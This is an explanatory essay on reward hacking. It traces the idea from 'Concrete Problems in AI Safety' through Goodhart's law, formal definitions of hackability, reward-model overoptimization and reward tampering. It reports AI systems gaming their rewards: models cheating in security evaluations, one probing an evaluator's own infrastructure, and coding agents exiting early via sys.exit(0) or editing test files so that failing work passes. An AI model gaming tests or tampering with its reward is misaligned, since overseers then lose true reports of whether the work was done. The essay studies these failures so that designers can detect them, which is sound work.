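# Reward hacking as proxy optimization in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" (2016)

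## What the 2016 paper means by reward hacking

Reward hacking happens when an AI system earns a high score by satisfying its objective as written without doing what its designer wanted. The term comes from reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward and shifts toward the actions that earn more. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presents reward hacking as one of five research problems about accidents in machine learning.

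Much of the public discussion of AI accidents at the time concerned superintelligent machines with badly specified goals. Amodei and colleagues thought researchers could discuss accidents without such scenarios, and that dwelling on them led to imprecise speculation. Olah (2016) called most earlier discussion "very hypothetical and speculative" in *Bringing Precision to the AI Safety Discussion*, which announced the paper on Google's research blog. Christiano and Greg Brockman reported in OpenAI's *Concrete AI safety problems* (2016) that many machine learning researchers wondered how much safety research anyone could do yet. In response, Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments for each of the paper's five problems.

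Amodei described the motive at more length that August in an interview for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks from powerful technologies (Conn 2016, *Transcript*). He had found a fair amount of earlier work on ways machine learning goes wrong, but it was scattered across largely unrelated fields, and much of it predated the recent advances in neural networks. He had also read Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky on machines smarter than humans and found them thought-provoking. He wanted something in between, about systems that people were building or would build within a few years.

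### The office robot and its score

The paper's running example is a fictional robot that cleans an office. The robot is the *agent*, the thing that acts. Its *policy* is how it chooses an action in each situation, such as where to drive, what to pick up, or when to look around. The designer's *true objective* is a clean office. No instrument measures an office's cleanliness directly, so the designer uses a *proxy*, a measurable substitute such as the number of messes the robot's camera can see. The *reward function* is the rule that turns what the robot does into a score, for example minus one point for every mess in view. Training then changes the policy to raise the score.

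Suppose the office starts the day with ten messes. A policy that cleans up eight of them leaves two in view and scores minus two. A policy that shuts off the camera leaves all ten on the floor but none in view, and scores zero. The reward function therefore ranks the second policy higher, although anyone who works in the office would prefer the first.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" lists several ways a cleaning robot could hack a reward function that penalizes it for each mess it sees. The robot might cover messes with material it cannot see through, or hide when people are around so that they cannot point out new kinds of mess. Changing the reward function does not obviously help. If the designer instead rewards the robot for each mess it cleans, it can make messes in order to clean them.

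### Where it sits among accidents

Amodei and colleagues define an accident as a case in which a designer had an objective in mind, perhaps only an informal one, and the system produced harmful and unexpected results. They sort accidents by where the process went wrong.

Sometimes the formal objective is wrong, so maximizing it does harm "even in the limit of perfect learning and infinite data". In other cases, the designer knows the right objective, or at least has a way of evaluating it, but cannot practically do so often. For example, a robot that should throw away candy wrappers but set aside cellphones could always get this right by asking the owner about every object, but Amodei remarked in the interview that nobody would buy such a robot. The objective can also be right but the learning flawed, because the system has too little data or badly chosen data. A robot that experiments with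 mopping may put a wet mop in an electrical outlet, and one trained on factory floors may use chemicals that ruin an office.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" classes reward hacking as a problem caused by a wrong objective, along with negative side effects, another of its five problems. The two are easy to confuse. In the paper's example of a side effect, a robot rewarded for moving a box across a room knocks over a vase on the way. The robot completes the task, but its objective leaves out the rest of the room. In reward hacking, the agent earns the reward without completing the task.

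The line between reward hacking and problems with objectives that are hard to evaluate often is less sharp. Explaining the latter in the interview, Amodei said the robot might need a "cheaper proxy" to predict whether a person is happy with its work. In its announcement, OpenAI called the gap between easily evaluated approximations and what people care about an important source of accidents. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" notes that this gap makes reward hacking worse, and that thorough oversight might catch a hack. If the objective is only hard to evaluate, a sound judgment exists and can correct the proxy from time to time. But a designer with the wrong objective has mistaken the proxy for the goal, and nothing in the training process will reveal the mistake.

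### A bug is part of the environment

The paper defines reward hacking as a case in which the objective function allows a clever shortcut that formally earns the maximum score but "perverts the spirit of the designer's intent". Its first example is a buffer overflow, a bug in which a program writes more data into a block of memory than the block can hold, and the excess spills into adjacent memory. If the code computing the reward had such a bug, some odd sequence of actions could trigger it and produce an enormous score. To the agent, the bug is simply part of how the environment works, and exploiting it is as valid a strategy as any other, because training supplies only actions and scores and doesn't mark which scores the designer intended.

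The definition therefore requires neither malice nor an understanding of the designer's wishes. Neither was present in one real case the paper describes. Researchers used a genetic algorithm, a search method that keeps and varies the best candidates over many generations, to produce a circuit that would keep time. The search instead produced a radio that picked up the regular emissions of a nearby PC.

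In the interview, Amodei compared reward hacking to the behavior of a dishonest cleaner. Most cleaners are honest, he said, but a dishonest one whose work he never checked might find it easier to shove everything into a closet where he wouldn't look. (The transcript attributes this answer to Seth Baum of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, who was asking the questions, but the speaker is plainly replying to Baum and refers to what "we discuss" in the paper.) The comparison works well for incentives, because in both cases weak checking and an easier route to the same reward lead to the same result. It works less well for psychology, since the dishonest cleaner knows what the client wanted and the robot may not.

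### Bad designers or general causes

One objection is that reward hacking is a matter of individual competence, which leaves nothing for machine learning researchers to study. On this view, someone wrote each hacked reward badly, and the remedy is to write a better one.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" suggests that, when different people using different methods run into similar failures, it is more fruitful to look for and address the general causes that make a good objective hard to choose than to treat each case separately. Genetic algorithms had produced formally correct solutions that nobody wanted, reinforcement learning agents had found glitches that let them win video games, and researchers had studied a form of the problem in systems that place advertisements. The paper makes the same argument about side effects. Knocking over furniture is bad for almost any task, so a solution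 might carry over from one robot to another.

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" cautiously infers from a fairly small set of examples that reward hacking "may be a deep and general problem". The argument supports a claim about where effort is useful, though it does not show that designers are blameless. If the difficulty arises because, say, a robot sees only part of a room, then a more careful designer still faces it on the next project.

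The paper lists six sources of reward hacking: goals the agent can only partly observe, complicated systems with exploitable bugs, rewards that depend on abstract concepts a model has to learn, Goodhart's law, feedback loops in which part of the objective amplifies itself, and the need to compute any reward on something physical, which the agent might tamper with. Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once someone uses it as a target. For example, a robot rewarded for using bleach might pour it down the drain.

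The 2016 paper lists Goodhart's law as one of six sources of reward hacking, but later authors treat it as covering all of them. In their survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe reward hacking, including tampering with tests and sensors, as rooted in Goodhart's law. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) cites the 2016 paper among analyses that often interpret hacking as a manifestation of the law, and *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) lists it under "Reward hacking and Goodhart's law". This is a fair summary of the later field, but it oversimplifies what Amodei and colleagues wrote, because a buffer overflow in the scoring code appears to be a different sort of problem from a badly chosen measure.

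### Two predictions

Amodei and colleagues expected reward hacking to become more common as agents and environments grow more complex, because more complicated programs have more bugs and more capable agents have more strategies for exploiting them. They granted that the problem might not arise in the relatively simple systems of 2016, or that engineers could correct it during development without much harm. In the announcement, Olah likewise called all five problems "minor issues today".

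The problem is no longer confined to toy systems. In July 2026 the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a study of tests in which models must find a hidden string of characters by hacking into a simulated system, within set rules. Every model in the study tried to cheat some of the time, for instance by searching the internet for solutions or attacking machines that were off limits. In one test, which a configuration error had made impossible to solve, the model wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own evaluation infrastructure. AISI found no clear relationship between how capable a model was and how often it cheated. Its explanation is that the details of training, including alignment training, matter a great deal.

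Figures from late 2026 also vary widely. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the share of runs in which an agent cheated at ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. In reports dated within one week of November 2026, the share was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, 8.0% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 18.6% for its Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

Neither set of results is a clean test of the prediction. Both compare finished models on fixed tasks, so they leave out the growing complexity of environments, which was half of the claim. Both also measure models after their developers have had the chance to train against cheating. The data do not fit the simple reading that smarter models cheat more often. The prediction could still hold for the hacks available to a system, rather than the ones it uses. AISI also warns that even if the rate of cheating stays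 constant, more capable models may cheat in ways that are harder to detect and do more damage.

Amodei and colleagues also predicted that once an agent has found an easy way to get high reward, it "won't be inclined to stop", which matters most for agents that run for a long time. Training moves a policy toward higher scores, and the hack already scores well, so training does not push the policy away from it.

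Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, observed something close to this. They trained language models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters on small grid worlds with two scores. The models were trained to increase the *observed reward* and never received the *hidden reward*, which measures the true objective. In one grid world, Boat Race, the designer wants the agent to complete laps of a track and rewards it for crossing arrow tiles in the right direction. The models learned to step back and forth over a single arrow. At 7 and 14 billion parameters, the observed reward settled at about 22 while the hidden reward ended near zero, compared with roughly 50 for completing laps. Before training, the same models scored near the minimum and showed no comparable gap between the two rewards, so the training produced the gap.

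The details suggest that the 2016 reasoning, if anything, understated the problem. Çağatan and Zhao estimate that the best attainable observed reward in Boat Race is also about 50, so the models stayed with a hack that earned less observed reward than completing laps would have. The training method compares several attempts at the same task and reinforces the better ones, but none of the attempts included a full lap, so there was nothing better to reinforce. In a second grid world, a prompt that urged the model to question the obvious move delayed the exploit but didn't prevent it. These are small models in very small worlds, and the 14-billion-parameter runs on the two grid worlds with a hackable reward stopped before they had fully converged. Çağatan and Zhao leave open whether the results transfer to coding agents.

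### Whose intent

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* defines both accidents and reward hacking with reference to what the designer intended. Raji and Dobbe (2024), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, object to starting from the designer's intent. They compared three of the 2016 paper's five problems (safe exploration, side effects and scalable oversight, though not reward hacking) with real cases. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review operators' behavior but rarely did, and US crash investigators blamed an "inadequate safety culture". Raji and Dobbe argue that terms centered on the designer's objective and the agent's behavior leave out causes of this kind. They add that using these terms means assuming a benevolent designer, when companies sometimes choose objectives they know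 will harm other people.

Amodei and colleagues had already answered part of this by limiting the paper to unintended harm from poor design. They listed privacy, fairness, security, abuse, transparency and policy as separate topics, some overlapping with accidents, and wrote that research on them had "both urgency and great promise". Their definition of an accident excludes a company knowingly profiting at its users' expense.

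The paper's scope does not exclude the Uber crash, though, because the crash was an accident by the paper's own definition, even though its main cause was managerial. Reward hacking could also have a mainly managerial cause. The paper's six sources all concern agents, rewards and environments, so they don't explain why a company picked a convenient measure or why nobody looked in the closet. Also, because the definition refers to intent, a system that is rewarded for clicks and gets them has not hacked its reward if clicks are what the firm wanted, even if they harm the people who click.

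## How a measure fails when it is optimized

The first step in checking a reward function for hacks is to write down the true objective and the proxy separately. For the cleaning robot, the true objective might be "messes cleaned by the end of the shift" and the proxy "liters of bleach used". The true objective can be rough, as long as someone could use it to judge which of two days' work was better, because the problem arises when the proxy ranks those days in the opposite order. Wang and colleagues define a misspecified reward as one that fails to preserve the true objective's ordering of outcomes.

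### The wording of Goodhart's law

"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" describes a designer who picks an objective that seems highly correlated with success at the task, but the correlation breaks down when the objective is strongly optimized. The paper relates this to Goodhart's law from economics, which says that a metric used as a target "ceases to be a good metric".

In a 1975 paper on British monetary policy, the economist Charles Goodhart wrote that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The familiar, less technical version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", is usually credited to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who used it in 1997 when writing about audits of British universities. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) instead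 credits it to a 1996 essay by Keith Hoskin.

The 2016 paper's one-sentence statement is close to Strathern's, but its explanation is closer to Goodhart's, that a regularity that holds under ordinary conditions fails once someone acts on it. Strathern's wording suggests that a measure fails as soon as it becomes a target. Goodhart's "tend to" and the paper's emphasis on strong optimization allow for a measure that works for a while and then fails, as experiments have often found.

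### Bleach by the liter

In the paper's example, a robot's success at cleaning is ordinarily proportional to the amount of bleach it uses. This proportion can break when the robot is rewarded for each liter used. Suppose, with invented numbers, that cleaning a mess takes three minutes and 0.1 liter, while pouring bleach down the drain takes one minute per liter. In three minutes, the robot can earn a reward of 0.1 by cleaning the mess or 3 by pouring bleach down the drain.

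| What the robot does | Minutes | Messes cleaned (true objective) | Liters used (reward) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleans 10 messes | 30 | 10 | 1 |
| Cleans 15 messes | 45 | 15 | 1.5 |
| Cleans 20 messes | 60 | 20 | 2 |
| Cleans 10 messes, then pours | 60 | 10 | 31 |
| Pours for the whole hour | 60 | 0 | 60 |

On the three days when the robot only cleans, the reward tracks cleaning perfectly. A designer with a year of such records would have no statistical reason to doubt the measure, but the records would include no day on which the robot poured bleach down the drain.

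Once the robot has filled its hour, each mess it skips frees three minutes. It loses 0.1 liter of reward and gains three liters, a net gain of 2.9. Among policies that fill the hour, the reward therefore equals 60 minus 2.9 for every mess cleaned, and the correlation between reward and messes cleaned has gone from exactly 1 to exactly minus 1. The designers could have discovered this by asking what else uses up bleach, but not by collecting more data from days when the robot used bleach only for cleaning.

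### When a pair of rewards is hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, turned this kind of reversal into a formal definition. Write J_proxy(π) for the proxy reward that a policy π earns on average, called its expected return, and J_true(π) for its expected return under the true objective. The two rewards are *hackable*, relative to an environment and a set of policies, if the set contains policies π and π′ such that

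J_proxy(π′) > J_proxy(π) and J_true(π′) < J_true(π).

In words, some change of policy raises the expected proxy return and lowers the expected true return. The bleach rewards meet this condition because switching from an hour of cleaning to an hour of pouring raises the proxy return from 2 to 60 and lowers the true return from 20 to 0.

An unhackable proxy can still be incomplete. Skalse and colleagues imagine a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, which matter equally to the owner. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning both other rooms. A reward of one point each for the attic and the bedroom omits the kitchen. If the robot can only clean a room or leave it, this proxy is still unhackable, because no choice of rooms that scores higher on it is worse for the owner.

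That guarantee disappears if the robot can act at random. Suppose it flips a coin, cleans the attic on heads and does nothing on tails. Its expected proxy return is 0.5, while a robot that always cleans the kitchen gets zero. But the coin-flipping robot cleans only half a room on average, and the other robot cleans a whole one.

Skalse and colleagues prove that the problem is general. Across all stochastic policies, which may choose actions with any probabilities, two rewards are unhackable only if one of them gives every policy the same return or both rank all policies identically. A policy's expected return is the sum of how often it takes each action in each state, weighted by the reward. If two rewards meet neither condition, some small change to these frequencies increases one sum and decreases the other, and a stochastic policy can make that change. Considering only policies that score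 close to the maximum on the proxy doesn't prevent this, because small changes remain possible among them.

The result does not always hold for a finite list of policies, as the three rooms show. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects Skalse and colleagues' guarantee that useful unhackable pairs exist on such lists. The guarantee fails if the policies' action frequencies all lie on a single line. The paper also derives their impossibility result from a broader theorem, which covers agents that have the right reward but plan with a wrong model of their environment.

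Training may not find a hack even when one exists. If the bleach robot never pours any bleach away during training, training cannot reinforce pouring. Skalse and colleagues write that hackability "is far from a guarantee of hacking". Their definition makes no assumption about the path training takes, so two policies that no training run would ever reach are enough to make a pair of reward functions hackable. The definition is also symmetric, so it counts behavior that earns little proxy reward but does a great deal of good. Their example is an agent that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes.

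*Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, calls the unhackability test "clearly too restrictive" for identifying reasonable proxies. In a talk on the paper, *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw proposed judging a proxy relative to a reference policy instead. By that standard, bleach use is a reasonable proxy if it tracks cleaning under an honest reference policy, and hacking occurs if optimizing it leaves the office dirtier than that policy did. This definition seems closer to what people worry about, but it requires a sensible reference policy.

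### How far optimization can go

A cleaning robot could follow many policies between cleaning all day and pouring bleach down the drain for an hour. Gao and colleagues measured how true reward changes across a similar range of policies when the proxy is a *reward model*, a model trained to predict which of two outputs people would prefer.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" (2022) used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges, because collecting enough human judgments was too expensive, and treated its scores as the truth. The paper trained smaller proxy models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the gold model's choices between pairs of answers. It then optimized against the proxies in two ways: reinforcement learning, and best-of-n sampling, which draws n answers and keeps the one with the highest proxy score.

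To measure the amount of optimization, they used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which expresses how far a policy's distribution of outputs has moved from where it started. With d as the square root of this divergence, the gold score R followed two formulas:

- Best-of-n sampling: R(d) = d(α − βd)
- Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The coefficient α determines the early gains, and β determines the losses that later outweigh them. The best-of-n curve is a parabola. The gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at d = α/β, while the proxy score keeps rising. Gao and colleagues chose this formula after seeing results for samples of up to 1,000 answers, and it then correctly predicted results for up to 60,000.

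Independent, normally distributed error in the proxy can't explain the fall. If the proxy were the gold score plus such error, outputs with higher proxy scores would still be better on average, though by less than the scores suggest. If the gold score and the error had equal variance, the gold score would rise by half a point on average for each extra proxy point, however high the proxy score went.

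Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. For instance, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after it stops helping. Bleach use fails as a measure of cleaning in the same way, because it tracked cleaning when nobody was pouring bleach down the drain.

Larger proxies and more data reduced the damage, but a larger policy did not overoptimize more. This fits poorly with the 2016 expectation that more capable agents hack more, though Gao and colleagues compared only two policy sizes. The experiments also used models from the GPT-3 generation, and a gold model replaced human judges, so the results leave out the mistakes people make when judging answers. Gao and colleagues warned that their curves might not hold for systems that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

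The 2022 work found no clean formula for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. In their theory, the largest achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as √min(log M, K), where M is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and K is the KL divergence allowed. Further optimization can increase the true reward until K reaches about log M. Beyond that, the data can't support further improvement, and the risk of overoptimization grows.

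Aouad and colleagues tested how peak gold reward depends on the amount of data, using a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, the predicted curve accounted for 99.2% of the variation, against 57.1% for a straight line. A plain logarithm accounted for 99.0%, so the slow growth is more certain than the exact formula. If the square-root term alone determined the achievable gain, 500 times as many comparisons would increase it by only about 40%. The researchers used best-of-n sampling and a reweighting of sampled answers, and have not yet tested the formula on policies trained by reinforcement learning or with human judgments.

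### Boats that go in circles

Scores that people write by hand fail too. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Amodei, describes an agent trained on the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Most people think the goal is to finish the race quickly, but the game gives points for hitting targets along the route and none directly for progress. OpenAI had assumed that the score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to hit them as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20% higher than human players.

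*Specification gaming* (DeepMind, 2020) explains the circling as a side effect of reward shaping, the practice of giving an agent smaller rewards on the way to a goal so that it learns faster. The points for targets changed the optimal policy because circling earned more than racing, so a better learning algorithm would not have helped.

Boat Race, the grid world in which Çağatan and Zhao's trained models stepped back and forth over one arrow, resembles that game on a smaller scale. One untrained model did complete laps: Qwen3-235B-Thinking, a much larger model that reasons at length before it acts. Without any description of the task, it averaged 48.4 in hidden reward, whereas the trained models had ended near zero. Its observed reward was only 24.1. Çağatan and Zhao put the maximum observed reward at about 50, but they inferred that figure from the original version of the grid world, which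 did not have their 50-step limit on episodes. If a model that goes round the track almost perfectly earns 24, the trained models' hack, at 22, earned only about two points less than the intended behavior. Training did miss a better policy, but the observed reward barely distinguished it from the hack.

In another grid world, Tomato Watering, the agent should water tomatoes but can use a bucket to make them all appear watered. Çağatan and Zhao tested only models that had not been trained on the task. GPT-5-mini averaged 13.3 in observed reward and 3.4 in hidden reward, while Qwen3-235B-Instruct averaged 5.0 in both. The gap for GPT-5-mini is consistent with use of the bucket, but the prompts mentioned neither the goal nor the reward, so the model could have reached the bucket without trying to raise any score.

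To test whether unclear instructions explain the gap between the two rewards, Çağatan and Zhao told Qwen3-235B-Instruct to complete laps in Boat Race. Its hidden reward rose from −9.1 to 22.0 and its observed reward from −19.9 to 6.8, still far below what the Thinking model achieved with no instructions. They conclude that the prompt is not the main problem, but the test doesn't quite establish that. The Instruct model began with poor scores on both rewards, so it was failing at the task rather than hacking it, and the instruction alone raised its hidden reward by 31 points. Çağatan and Zhao did not run the same test on the models that had learned the hack in training.

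Çağatan and Zhao also tried to fix the training, mostly in Absent Supervisor, a grid world where a shortcut carries a penalty only while a supervisor is present. They gave credit for individual steps as well as whole attempts, and extended the model's record of its recent moves from two steps to ten, but the model still took the shortcut. A small bonus for less predictable output changed nothing in Boat Race or elsewhere, and a bonus ten times larger made the output incoherent.

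Part of the difficulty may have little to do with proxies, because a model that explores too little can settle on a bad policy even when its reward is right. In Island Navigation, the observed reward is the true objective, yet most of the trained models learned to walk into the water because they lost fewer points by ending the episode quickly than by wandering around. Assigning credit more finely to individual steps did not fix this.

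### Feedback loops

Amodei and colleagues list feedback loops as a separate source of reward hacking but say they can be considered a special case of Goodhart's law, in which the correlation between the measure and the goal breaks because part of the objective amplifies itself. Their example is an ad placement system that shows popular ads in larger type, which makes those ads more popular still.

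Suppose two ads are equally useful, and one happens to get a few more clicks on Monday. On Tuesday the system displays that ad in larger type, so it gets more clicks, and the system makes the type larger still. Clicks were a fair guide to how useful people found each ad at the start of the week, but by Friday they mostly reflect the size of the type. This happens while the system keeps applying its original rule, without finding a new strategy as the bleach robot did.

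OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a loop in language models. After the launch of GPT-5.1, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%. OpenAI later traced much of the habit to "Nerdy", an optional personality that produced 2.5% of responses and 66.7% of goblin mentions. These figures imply nearly 80 times as many goblin mentions per response with the personality as without it.

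A reward meant to encourage a playful, nerdy style caused the model to mention goblins and gremlins more often. In 76.2% of the datasets that OpenAI audited, this reward tended to score answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above other answers to the same problem. That preference is ordinary proxy failure, with creature words serving as a proxy for playfulness. But during training, mentions also increased without the Nerdy prompt, by nearly the same proportion as with it. According to OpenAI, training rewarded some playful answers that contained the words, the model then used the words more often, and some of its answers became examples for further training, which strengthened the habit.

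The feedback loop here came from reusing the model's own answers in training, whereas in the advertising case the reward amplified itself. OpenAI found many creature words in the training examples for GPT-5.5, which supports this explanation, but it reports no experiment in which it stopped the reuse, so it is unclear how much the loop contributed.

OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March 2026, removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before the company found the cause. The model never launched with that personality, yet it mentioned goblins more often than its predecessor, and OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, to suppress the mentions.

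## Four other sources, and whether they are proxy failures too

Goodhart's law and feedback loops are two of the six sources of reward hacking in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. The other four are partially observed goals, complicated systems, abstract rewards and environmental embedding. Environmental embedding refers to the fact that a physical device has to compute each reward.

### Goals the agent can only partly see

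Most reinforcement learning research assumes that the agent experiences its reward directly. A cleaning robot can't, because its task is to clean the whole office and its camera shows only part of it. Amodei and colleagues point out that the designer then has to reward an imperfect measure, such as how few messes the robot sees, and that the robot can improve its score by closing its eyes.

In principle, a reward without this weakness always exists. Let h be everything the robot has seen and done so far, P(s | h) the probability that the office is in state s given that history, and R(s) the true reward for that state. Then define

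r(h) = Σ P(s | h) R(s), summed over all states s.

r(h) is the expected true reward given the history h. Its average over the histories that a policy produces equals the policy's average true reward, so the same policy maximizes both. Suppose the robot sees ten messes and then shuts off its camera. The penalty for messes in view drops to zero, but r(h) stays at minus ten because the history contains no evidence that the messes are gone.

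However, computing r(h) requires a complete record of the past and a correct model of how messes come and go. Amodei and colleagues call such a reward "prohibitively hard to use in practice". In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) prove a related result, which shows that a suitable reward function can exist and still be of little use. If some fixed policy reliably does the task, a reward function based on the full history can be defined to give reward only while the agent's actions match that policy. But a designer who could write that reward function could more easily have programmed the policy itself.

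People who judge an agent can have the same limited view. In 2017, researchers trained a simulated robot hand to grasp an object by repeatedly showing a person two video clips and asking which looked closer to the goal. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences*, the hand learned to hover in the camera's line of sight to the object, which looked like a grasp on video even though the hand held nothing. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behavior, attributes this to the single camera angle. The evaluators knew what grasping was, but they couldn't see whether it was happening. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help people judge depth.

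Tests of coding agents can miss similar problems, because they check what a program does and not where the agent got it. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) cites an audit by Cursor, which makes a code editor. Cursor had a model review 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a benchmark of software problems. The reviewing model classified 63% of the successful solutions as known ones that the agent had looked up rather than worked out.

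For any reward based on observations, a designer should ask what the agent could do to change the observation without changing the thing observed.

### More code and more strategies

One source of reward hacking is complicated systems, which is why Amodei and colleagues predicted that hacking would become more common. If each component of a system has an independent 1% chance of containing an exploitable flaw, the chance of at least one flaw is about 10% with 10 components and about 95% with 300. A flaw is harmless until the agent uses a strategy that exploits it, so the risk depends on the agent's range of behavior as well as the amount of code.

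Their example is a bug in some versions of Super Mario. A particular sequence of moves lets the player run arbitrary code, which could include code that sets the score. Everitt and colleagues label the example "partially real" because the bug exists but an AI agent using it to raise a score is hypothetical.

Coding agents can exploit much simpler flaws. Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, trained the language model Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests. One way to pass was to call `sys.exit(0)`, which ends the program before any test makes its check and returns the exit code for success, so a grader that relies on that exit code records a pass. In the runs where the model learned to hack, by this or other means, it hacked nearly every time by the end of training. The prompt had hinted at the hacks, so the experiment is better evidence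 of how quickly training reinforces an exploit than of how often a model would discover one unaided.

A designer can look for such flaws by asking what score the grader gives when a program crashes, quits early or never reaches the tests.

### Concepts that a model has to learn

Some goals are too abstract for a designer to write as a formula, so a neural network has to learn them from examples. Amodei and colleagues warn that such networks are vulnerable to adversarial counterexamples, which are inputs altered so that the network makes a mistake. They add that a learned reward with very many inputs may have "pathologically high values along at least one dimension".

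For example, a score might be the sum of 10,000 pixel values, each multiplied by a weight of plus or minus 0.01. Changing every pixel by 0.1, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, adds 10 points to the score. Each change is inconspicuous, but together they could affect the score more than everything a person would notice in the picture. A neural network is more complicated than a sum, but training a policy against it also amounts to a search for whatever raises the score.

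The reward model behind ChatGPT's goblins is a mild recent example. Rogero reports that it scored outputs mentioning creatures higher than similar outputs that didn't, but does not report that the scores were absurdly high. The case therefore supports the warning about learned concepts better than the warning about pathologically high values.

A reward can also fail to capture an abstract concept when no neural network is used to compute it. Dharna and colleagues recount how Whidden, training an agent to play Pokémon Red, wanted to reward exploration. The program stored shrunken copies of the screens the agent had seen and gave a reward whenever the current screen had no close match. The agent left its staring room, then settled in a part of the first town where animated water, flowers and wandering characters kept producing new screens, so it earned rewards without visiting new places. Raising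 the threshold for novelty solved the problem, and the agent went on to explore the rest of the map.

Before using a learned reward, a designer should ask which inputs would earn a very high score but look plainly wrong to a person, and whether anyone has searched for them.

### Rewards inside the world

In reinforcement learning theory, reward comes from the environment, and Amodei and colleagues take this literally. Even the score of a board game exists in some sensor or set of transistors, which an agent able to act broadly enough could alter. If a person provides the reward, the agent has an incentive to coerce or harm that person. The paper calls interfering with the reward in these ways a particularly difficult form of reward hacking to avoid.

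Everitt and colleagues call such interference *reward tampering* and describe two kinds. An agent can alter the reward function by changing its code or the feedback that trains it. Or it can leave the function unchanged and falsify its input, as with the bucket in Tomato Watering or a self-driving car that exploits a GPS bug so that it appears to have arrived.

They illustrate the first kind with a grid world in which the agent should push diamonds, but not rocks, into a goal area. Its reward is

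R = a × (diamonds in the goal area) + b × (rocks in the goal area).

The designer intends a = 1 and b = −1, but the agent can flip either number between 1 and −1 by standing on a certain tile. An agent that maximizes reward sets both to 1 and collects everything. With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, it receives 3, whereas the intended reward is −1.

Coding agents have done something similar with real files. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studied versions of two language models, gpt-oss-120b and Kimi K2.5, that the nonprofit Redwood Research had trained on programming tasks. The training rewarded solutions that passed tests, and both models learned to edit the test files.

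Here a designer should ask whether the agent can change anything that computes, stores or reports the score, including the judgment of the people who provide it.

### One failure or two

Wang and colleagues make the case that all of these are proxy failures. They define a *proxy gap*,

Δ(x, y) = r\*(x, y) − r̃(x, y),

where x is the task, y the model's output, r\* the true objective and r̃ the reward used in training. Reward hacking occurs when optimization shifts a model toward outputs that score high on r̃ but lower on r\*. Their survey sorts hacks into four levels, according to whether they exploit surface features such as length, shortcuts in reasoning, the evaluator, or the surrounding environment. Rewriting tests and tampering with rewards belong to the environment level.

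This works if r̃ means whatever number the training process receives. A program gets a passing score if it quits early or if its author has edited the tests, and in both cases the score is a proxy for working code. Hacking requires the gap between the reward and the true objective to differ between outputs, because a reward that was always exactly five points below the objective would still rank every output correctly.

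This definition is so broad that the claim is true but not very informative, because any score that goes wrong for any reason has a proxy gap. Wang and colleagues also propose that training compresses complex human values into a simple score, so that a valid proof and a fabricated one, for example, may score the same. This explanation is easier to test against the cases. It fits learned reward models and tests that check only final answers, but it fits `sys.exit(0)` poorly, because the rule "every test must pass" was simple to begin with and the grader went wrong by recording a pass without running the tests.

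The objection to a single account is that a reward can fail at two points. The designer writes a rule to represent a goal, and a machine applies the rule to produce a number. The rule can fail to match the goal, as when a robot is rewarded for each liter of bleach it uses, or the number can fail to match the rule because of a bug in the scoring code or an altered sensor. A better measure would help with the bleach problem, but a robot with a perfect rule for clean offices could still overwrite the number. Likewise, Everitt and colleagues note that their methods for removing the incentive to tamper leave open the problem of specifying a good reward.

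Dharna and colleagues similarly distinguish flawed rewards, which researchers usually fix by changing what they reward, from poorly constrained environments, which they fix by repairing bugs or enforcing rules. In one of their examples, Baker and colleagues trained two teams to play hide-and-seek in a physics simulator. Seekers learned to ride on top of boxes to reach the hiders' shelters, and hiders learned to push ramps through the walls and out of the play area. The reward for hiding or finding was what the researchers wanted, but the simulator allowed moves they hadn't intended.

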